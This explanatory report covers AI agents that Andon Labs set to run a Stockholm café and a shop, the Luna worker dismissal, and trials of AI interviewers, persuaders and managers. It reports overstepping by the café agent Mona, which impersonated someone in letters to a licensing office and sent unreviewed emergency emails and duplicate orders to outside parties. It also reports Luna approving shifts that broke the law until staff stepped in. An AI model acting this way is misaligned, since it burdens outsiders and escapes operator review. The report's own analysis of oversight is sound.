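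The baristas had formal contracts with Andon Labs, so the company would have owed them their wages and expenses if the café closed. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, told Fortune that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. Without the inspectors' own account, it is hard to know whether they assessed Mona's behaviour as a manager, including the night-time messages and the leave requests, or mainly the contracts and the kitchen.

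*AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, suggests otherwise, but it is poor evidence. It is labelled as AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. It also contradicts itself, since the summary says no direct harm has occurred yet, but the explanation below it says the café has already led to violations of labour rights.

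In an interview relayed by InternetUA, Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Andon Labs would be the obvious party to hold legally responsible, but his larger point was that an organisation has to notice mistakes before they hurt someone. At the café, the baristas had to do this. They could see that eggs didn't belong in the oven, but spoiled food can be harder to spot.

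### The police and the suppliers

The baristas knew who their manager was and were paid for the time they spent on Mona's mistakes. The police officer who returned the sketch and the suppliers had not agreed to take part. The suppliers often received several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to cancel or change an order.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, considers it unethical to take people's time in this way. He had criticised the AI Village for sending thank-you emails to programmers, and he thinks the café's conduct was much worse. People can delete an unwanted email, but a supplier has to deal with a mistaken order and an official has to process an application. He wants operators to review any agent action that affects people outside the experiment.

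His argument is strongest for the public authorities. A supplier earns money from the café's orders and can charge for late changes or drop a difficult customer. The police can't refuse to read an application because the last one was bad, and other applicants may have to wait longer. One returned sketch is a small burden, and people submit poor drawings too, but a human applicant could have gone outside to look at the street before drawing it.

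Andon Labs defends the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before companies let agents work without oversight. The company controlled the lease, the budget and the employment contracts, but it had much less control over what Mona sent to the licensing department, as the second impersonation showed. A person who approved outgoing mail could have stopped that impersonation and would have had only a few such letters to read. Checking every order might have taken more time, but flagging the third order to the same supplier in two days would have caught most of the duplicates.

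### Why the mistakes kept happening

Hanna Petersson suspects that Mona's limited context window caused the ordering problems. She explained that Mona forgets placing an order once it drops out of the window. This fits the duplicate orders and probably the pile of gloves. Grzelczak found the same weakness when he played chess with Mona, which gave up after a few moves because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. Luna's repeated candle orders may have the same cause, and Stan reports that Luna also forgot an attendance policy it had written.

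Some of Mona's mistakes came from lacking facts about the premises that anyone standing there would have had, rather than from forgetting old orders. These include the eggs it bought in the first week, the sketch of an unseen street and the driver without a key. A list of the kitchen equipment, some photos and a habit of asking the baristas before buying something new would have helped. Cameras alone are not enough, since Luna had one and still bought too many candles.

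The missed deadlines probably have another cause. An agent acts only when its software prompts it, so an order deadline can pass unnoticed if no message or reminder arrives in time. Mona responded quickly when it received a lease, a complaint from a barista or an offer from a customer. It did much worse with bread orders, which it had to remember on afternoons when nobody had written to it. Luna's empty rota on opening day looks similar. This explanation is less certain than the other two because Andon Labs has not published when its software prompted either agent. The midnight messages show that Mona was at least sometimes active outside opening hours.

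These causes need different fixes. A stock record that updates itself would prevent many duplicates, as Anthropic had hoped when it gave Claudius one. An alarm an hour before the wholesaler's deadline would help with the bread. Even with both, Mona would not have known that the kitchen had no stove.

Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted by InternetUA, blames the operators instead, arguing that they told an AI to run a café without a proper framework. Resident makes much the same point about Luna. The criticism is fair, because spending limits and minimum stock levels are routine in catering. But Andon Labs wanted to see what the agent would do with very few instructions, and detailed rules would have tested the people who wrote them as much as Mona.

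## Could an AI manager discipline and dismiss a worker?

In summer 2026, Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people at Andon Labs reminded it of its own lateness rule. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, so its people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Andon Labs made the dismissal public on 14 August in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The dismissal probably happened some weeks earlier, because News Anyway places an incident from July after it.

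| Stage | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Wrote a handbook with a lateness rule | Asked whether the shop had workplace rules |
| The worker's 23 shifts | Excused the lateness and logged 6 of 17 cases | Spoke to the worker several times |
| First prompt | Found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning | Told Luna to search its memory for the handbook |
| Second prompt | Recommended dismissal | Told Luna about the talks and asked if the job suited the worker |
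| Outcome | Suggested a respectful talk in person | Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker |

### A lateness rule that Luna did not apply

Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that, under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning. Further lateness could then lead to shorter hours or dismissal. According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article by The Decoder, Luna finished the handbook six days before the hire. News Anyway dates the handbook to after the shop opened on 1 April. If both are right, this worker joined after the opening, which may be why early reports counted two employees and a later one counted three.

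A worker who is late for three out of every four shifts reaches the limit within about a week of full-time work. But TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Even those six would have justified a warning if any three of them fell within 30 days.

Luna's messages made the rule harder to enforce. The worker once wrote that they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied "no problem at all", told them not to speed and said the hour from 10 to 11 was always quiet. The worker clocked in at 11:08. Mint also mentions a Sunday when the worker, alone on shift, opened the shop 68 minutes late. This was probably the same morning, since 11:08 is 68 minutes after 10.

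Only unexcused lateness counted under the handbook, and Luna had just excused this instance. A worker who received such replies could reasonably have concluded that the manager didn't mind.

Luna was lenient with everyone. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese-language account based on Andon Labs' post, reports that Luna's staff arrived late 27 times and that Luna never gave a formal warning for it. It also reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off. This seems to conflict with the earlier report that Mona ignored requests for leave, unless the 26 include only those the agents answered.

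One of the 26 came from a shop employee who wanted to attend a friend's graduation the next day. Luna found that nobody could cover the shift, and the employee decided it would be better to work after all. Luna insisted that the employee go, and the shop stayed closed for the day.

### From a verbal warning to dismissal

When Andon Labs finally told Luna to look for the handbook, Luna proposed a documented verbal warning about punctuality and accurate clocking in and out. It thought dismissal would be premature because there was "no prior formal step on file". The verbal warning was milder than the written warning that Luna's own rule allowed after three late arrivals. Luna added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting".

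An Andon Labs employee then told Luna that people had already held several formal talks with the worker in person. Huxiu reports that one was a formal warning. The Russian magazine Profile, in *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, quotes more of the message from the shop's logs. The employee wrote that something seemed to go wrong on each of the worker's shifts and asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right place for them. Lukas Petersson admitted that this was a leading question.

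Luna reviewed the rest of the worker's record. Besides the lateness, Huxiu lists unanswered messages, work not done as instructed, and $23 of snacks bought on the company card after the worker had already been caught doing this. Luna recommended parting ways with the worker. It suggested a short conversation in person because the worker was not comfortable with technology, and it wanted Andon Labs to thank them for their work.

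Sources disagree about whether Luna had tried discipline before. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, without taking any contractual action. Luna's remark that it had no formal step on file and Huxiu's account both count against this. The formal warning most likely came from Andon Labs' staff, and Luna may have added informal reminders or training. Luna either was never told about the staff's talks or lost its record of them.

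Luna could be strict about problems as they happened. The worker was still on the rota after Andon Labs had approved the dismissal, and during a solo shift they messaged that they were "heading out to the store, back soon". Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to turn round if they had already gone. At 16:10 the camera showed the shop empty with the door open, and Luna reported a "significant performance issue" to the people it calls the Board.

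That message needed an immediate answer, and Luna gave a sensible one. Each late arrival also came with a message, but none looked serious on its own. To notice the problem, Luna had to add up several weeks of small incidents and compare the total with a rule it could no longer see.

### Which model was managing the shop

The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna ran on when the shop opened. But Andon Labs tweeted that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 "at the time", in a tweet reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. The tweet is the better source, and Mint and TechFeed also name Opus 4.8. The Next Web probably took the older model from descriptions of the shop's launch.

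By July, Luna was running on a third model, Claude Fable 5. An employee wrote that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna told them "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as "no issue", News Anyway reports. Luna still did not enforce the rule, despite the newer model and a recent dismissal for the same offence.

The changes of model also complicate the claim that Luna forgot its own handbook. Sonnet 4.6 may well have written it, in which case Opus 4.8 was searching for a document written by another model. Andon Labs says the handbook had dropped out of the model's limited working memory, which would affect any of the three models. The operators could fix much of this simply, by including the handbook in every prompt and using ordinary timekeeping software to count late arrivals.

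### Seven models and a messy CV

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario on seven leading models, according to News Anyway. The company tweeted that "most models would have done the same" but gave no counts, so "most" could mean four, five or six of the seven.

The result also depends on whether the replay included the operator's leading question. If it did, the models' agreement may show only that they follow the operator's suggestion. A more informative test would give them the same attendance record without the question, then ask the question about a worker who was always on time.

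Huxiu gives figures for replays of two other decisions, with 21 runs for each, or three per model if Andon Labs used the same seven models. In the first, an employee saving for a car had asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, although Huxiu reports that local law forbids working more than seven days in a row, and Andon Labs' staff had to intervene. The models refused in two thirds of the runs, but their reason was the employee's tiredness, not the law. A model that reasons this way might agree once the employee insists that they feel fine.

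The second replay was about hiring. One applicant for the vacancy listed more than 15 previous jobs in a single block of text and missed the first interview. Luna still wanted to hire them, and Andon Labs' staff needed several exchanges to prevent it. In the replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs, and in 15 of those they treated the jumbled CV as a sign of experience.

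The models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs, which suggests that they gave little weight to obvious warning signs. They weren't necessarily wrong, since the applicant might have turned out to be good at the job. Mona was similarly generous in Stockholm, where it offered one barista more pay than they had asked for and agreed to raise the pay of others who emailed before starting work.

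The two weaknesses make each other worse. A manager that hires almost anyone needs to notice unsuitable workers quickly, but Luna took months to do so, even with a written rule and a camera.

### Who decided

Perrigo's *TIME* article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), presented the event as Claude firing a worker it managed. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) called it an apparent milestone in AI's move from workplace tool to workplace boss. That title is a poor description of the agent, which repeatedly told a late employee to drive safely.

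These headlines overstate Luna's role. It didn't notice the pattern, start the review or speak to the worker, and it had no legal power to end the contract. Andon Labs acknowledges, in an account quoted by Pirate Wires, that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Profile adds that software had already dismissed people, especially temporary workers under algorithmic supervision. The claim to be first therefore applies only to a language model acting as a manager.

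A person largely made the decision, but Luna did more than put it into words. When first asked to apply the handbook, Luna held back from dismissal because it could find no earlier warning. It was then told that the worker had been warned and had continued to be late, which made dismissal an option under its own rule. Luna's recommendation followed from the policy and the facts it had.

It is unclear from this one case whether the facts or the leading question persuaded Luna, because both came from the same employee at about the same time. Luna also had no way to check what people had said to the worker in person. Claudius had sometimes given in to confident messages that were false. The employee's report to Luna was presumably true, but in another workplace, a supervisor with a grudge could use a false report and a similar question to get an innocent person dismissed.

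Petersson says "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner" and denies that the experiment showed an AI being more ruthless or worse for the employee. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so he is probably right about the timing. However, people at Andon Labs knew about the problem and had formally warned the worker, yet kept them on until Luna recommended otherwise, perhaps because they wanted to see what it would do. This is evidence that people warned the worker sooner, but not that they would have dismissed them sooner.

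Luna's slowness to act wasn't clearly better for the worker either. A written warning in the second week would have given the worker a chance to change and keep the job. Instead, Luna excused the worker's behaviour in friendly messages for months, and the worker then lost the job over it.

The Next Web reports that Petersson told Business Insider his company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it saw no need to in this case. This is a useful protection against a manager that fires people arbitrarily, but it was a weaker check on this dismissal because the company reviewing the recommendation had also suggested it.

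He is more worried about later models. In remarks relayed by Profile, he said developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow their goals, and that letting such models fire people could lead to a future in which people don't want to live. Newer Claude models acted tougher in Andon Labs' simulations, which gives some support to this worry. But Fable 5's response to the 91-minute delay shows that toughness in a simulated market doesn't necessarily carry over to a real shop.

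### A dismissal as publicity

Barmann's complaint that press coverage serves as marketing for Andon Labs applies more strongly to the dismissal than to the shop in general. *TIME* published the story as an exclusive on the same day Andon Labs tweeted it, and the text of the tweet mentions neither the forgotten handbook nor the leading question. A verbal warning, which was Luna's first choice, would have attracted much less attention.

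The people who prompted and approved the decision had more to gain from a dismissal. This doesn't show that anyone pushed Luna towards one to get publicity. The worker's record gave ordinary reasons to act, and the company's longer post includes most of the details that make the story less dramatic.

### What the workers thought

According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". There may have been only one such worker, since Profile attributes a similar complaint to a single employee. Profile calls him Felix Carson, but he is presumably Felix Johnson, one of Luna's first hires. He said he was there because he needed a job, and hoped that AI managers would not become common.

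He found Luna lenient and agreed that a person would probably have dismissed his colleague earlier, so his objection wasn't to harsh treatment. His staying at the shop is poor evidence that he accepts an AI as his boss, because he says he needs the work.

Another employee, who spoke to Pirate Wires, was much more cheerful. He called the job "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and very strange to work with. He was more concerned that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably.

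The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, NDTV reports. Andon Labs partly blames Luna's soft management, according to Profile. But if the $7,500 monthly rent came out of the same account, it would account for $37,500 of the $38,814 drop, so lateness and a day's closure can't explain much of it.

The evidence against the dismissed worker comes almost entirely from their employer's records. The worker has not given a public account, so it is not known why they were late or whether they took Luna's messages as permission. Profile reports that they did not respond to a request for comment, and their name remains private by agreement with Andon Labs.

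## What do randomised trials say about whether people do what an AI asks?

None of the shops, events or email campaigns had a human-run version to compare it with. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to deal with either an AI or a human, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. If enough people take part, a clear difference in what the groups do afterwards is very likely due to that assignment.

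In trials published in 2025 and 2026, people answered an AI's interview questions, gave money when it asked and signed petitions it recommended. People were less willing to pay an overdue debt when an AI phoned them. Most exchanges lasted only minutes, and researchers or a company had arranged everything else.

### An AI interviewer with no power to hire

For the largest trial, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 of them qualified for an interview. The trial randomly assigned each applicant to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. The firm chose to assign about 60% to Anna and 20% to each of the other groups.

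Anna and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes. Anna said at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter reviewed both before deciding whether to offer a job. Anna therefore had much less power than Luna, which chose its own staff.

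| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) |

Applicants assigned to Anna were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be there a month later. That is eight to ten more people for every 1,000 applications. Luck alone would produce differences this large less than once in 1,000 trials. Only 15% of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers after AI interviews.

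Recruiters decided who got an offer, so the extra offers are not evidence that applicants obeyed Anna. Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters made more offers because Anna gathered more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters may also judge an interview differently when they did not conduct it, and they marked their own interviews in one group and Anna's in the other. That would not easily explain why, among applicants who accepted an offer, 73% of those interviewed by Anna started work, compared with 69% of those interviewed by a person.

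The better evidence of cooperation is that only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI. Technical faults affected 7% of Anna's interviews. In the group with a choice, 78% picked Anna. That share may have been raised by Anna itself phoning anyone who had not chosen in time and explaining how it worked before asking. Applicants who answered a survey found Anna less natural than a person but were about as likely to recommend the firm.

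Luna had predicted that mentioning an AI in a job listing would deter good applicants. Anna's results make this less likely but don't settle it, because Anna's applicants were not going to work for an AI and knew that a person would decide whether to hire them. Knowing this may matter, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection.

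Anna disclosed that it was an AI on every call, so the trial can't measure the effect of disclosure. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment that did, a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled salespeople did. When the AI began by disclosing what it was, its success rate fell by 80%. Anna's applicants had more to lose by hanging up than those borrowers did, since it would have ended their chance of a job.

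In a separate hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the people invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it. The comparison group had no interview at that stage, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have skipped an equally long interview with a person.

PSG had no part in the analysis, but after the study Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG and a five-year research partnership with it. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

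### Asking for part of a £1 bonus

Getting people to give something up is a harder test for an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers in a fundraising experiment. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The paper revises a June 2026 preprint, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans".

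The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some participants chatted by text with either Claude or a canvasser, typically for about ten minutes, without being told which. A third group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

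Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The 14.7p difference between them (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain than this difference, because the interval for the canvassers' effect is 1.5p to 11.6p and a small change in that effect would change the ratio a lot.

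Most of Claude's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything, which is the experiment's closest measure of uptake, was only six percentage points higher with Claude.

The canvassers had good reason to try, as they were paid £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. But they had to type every message live and could not paste in prepared text. The researchers accept that people may do better when speaking or meeting face to face. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

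Claude's effect on donations was about £325 in total across 1,528 people. The AI Village's agents raised more than that in their first fundraiser, but they had to find their own donors, who gave their own money. Claude's experiment supplied the participants, paid them for their time and gave each of them the £1 they could donate.

### Petitions, clicks and debts

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested actions that take slightly more effort. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

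A persuasive chat with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a chat about something neutral. These are large effects for conversations of about seven minutes. The experiment had no human persuaders, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better.

The first study also included a task closer to work, in which people could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks on average. This small effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. An AI that can persuade people to sign a petition may therefore have much less influence over how hard they work.

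The effect on actions occurred mostly among people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle for a persuasive AI may be getting people to engage with it at all. This fits the Village's record, where most help seems to have come from people who already followed the project.

The result was much less favourable in debt collection. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese consumer lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By day five, the lender had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from the AI group. Human callers then took over the AI group, and the gap fell to two points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30.

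That last gap barely closed over the following 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late on each of the next 12 monthly payments. An early conversation with an AI apparently made them slightly less cooperative with the company for a year.

Human callers phoned each borrower nearly once more a day, which explains part of the early gap. But even on the first call that a borrower answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less obligated to a machine than to a person.

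The AI's biggest upgrade during the study came in autumn 2021, so a current voice agent would probably hold a better conversation. But if borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine, better conversation will solve only part of the problem. That would also matter for an agent that runs a shop, which needs people to keep many promises, such as turning up for a shift.

### Work under an AI manager or judge

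Few trials of AI managers measure how much work people do. Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, randomly assigned teams of three to a human or an AI manager, but studied how the teams perceived the manager.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, used a setting closer to a workplace. They assigned 382 players of the video game Minecraft to human managers, human managers with AI advice, or one of two AI managers. The players had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, the manager rated their skill and paid them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

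Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. One AI manager, which followed rules that people had defined, paid 18 cents, about 40% less. Its workers reported no clear drop in motivation, but with fewer than 100 workers in each group, a small drop could have gone unnoticed. The other AI manager paid 11 cents, and its workers reported lower motivation.

Dong and colleagues warn that workers may quietly accept exploitation by an AI that seems impartial. Their experiment supports this for a session of about 40 minutes, but it provides little evidence on whether people follow an AI's instructions, because the AI managers only rated and paid people and the researchers had switched off communication between managers and workers. By contrast, Luna's first employee could bargain with it and got a raise.

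Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured output. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, and told some, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a person would. The best 30% of captions for each image earned a $1 bonus. The task, the criteria and the pay were the same for everyone.

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, a difference of 27.8% of a standard deviation. They spent less time on each caption, 85 seconds against 94. Their captions scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower for quality than others of the same length. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, a difference of 9.7 percentage points.

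The experiment shows that the judge's label alone can change how people work. The lower scores don't prove that the captions were worse overall, because longer captions may have scored better. A manager that counted only the amount of text would have thought the AI label a success. An agent running a shop has a similar problem if it judges its staff's work from photos and messages.

### From one conversation to weeks of management

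The trials' designers did most of a manager's work. PSG advertised the jobs, contacted the applicants, wrote the interview guide and employed the recruiters who made the decisions. In the donation experiment, the researchers chose the charity, found the participants and collected the money. Claude only had to hold the conversation, and its instructions already specified the goal and method.

The agents in the shops and at the events had to supply these things themselves. A persuasive message could not make up for the Village's imaginary mailing list or the bread that Mona had not ordered.

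Mistakes also add up over a longer job. Technical faults affected 7% of Anna's interviews, which is tolerable when a fault in one interview doesn't affect the others. If a manager's week depended on 20 exchanges, each with an independent 7% chance of failure, only about 23% of weeks would pass without a fault. A good manager could do much better by noticing failures and trying again, but in the trials the software and staff around the AI kept track of each person.

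Managing people for weeks also requires making exceptions, such as granting a day off, which nobody in the donation experiment had to request. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers who got their tasks from AI systems said they no longer had the people they used to ask questions, learn from and negotiate with. People in a ten-minute trial have little reason to do any of this.

*AI v.s. Humans as Managers* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2026) builds a related difference into an economic model, in which a human manager can adjust to a worker who is having a bad day, while an AI manager acts only on public information. This is an assumption rather than an experimental result, and Luna, which kept excusing a late worker, does not fit it well.
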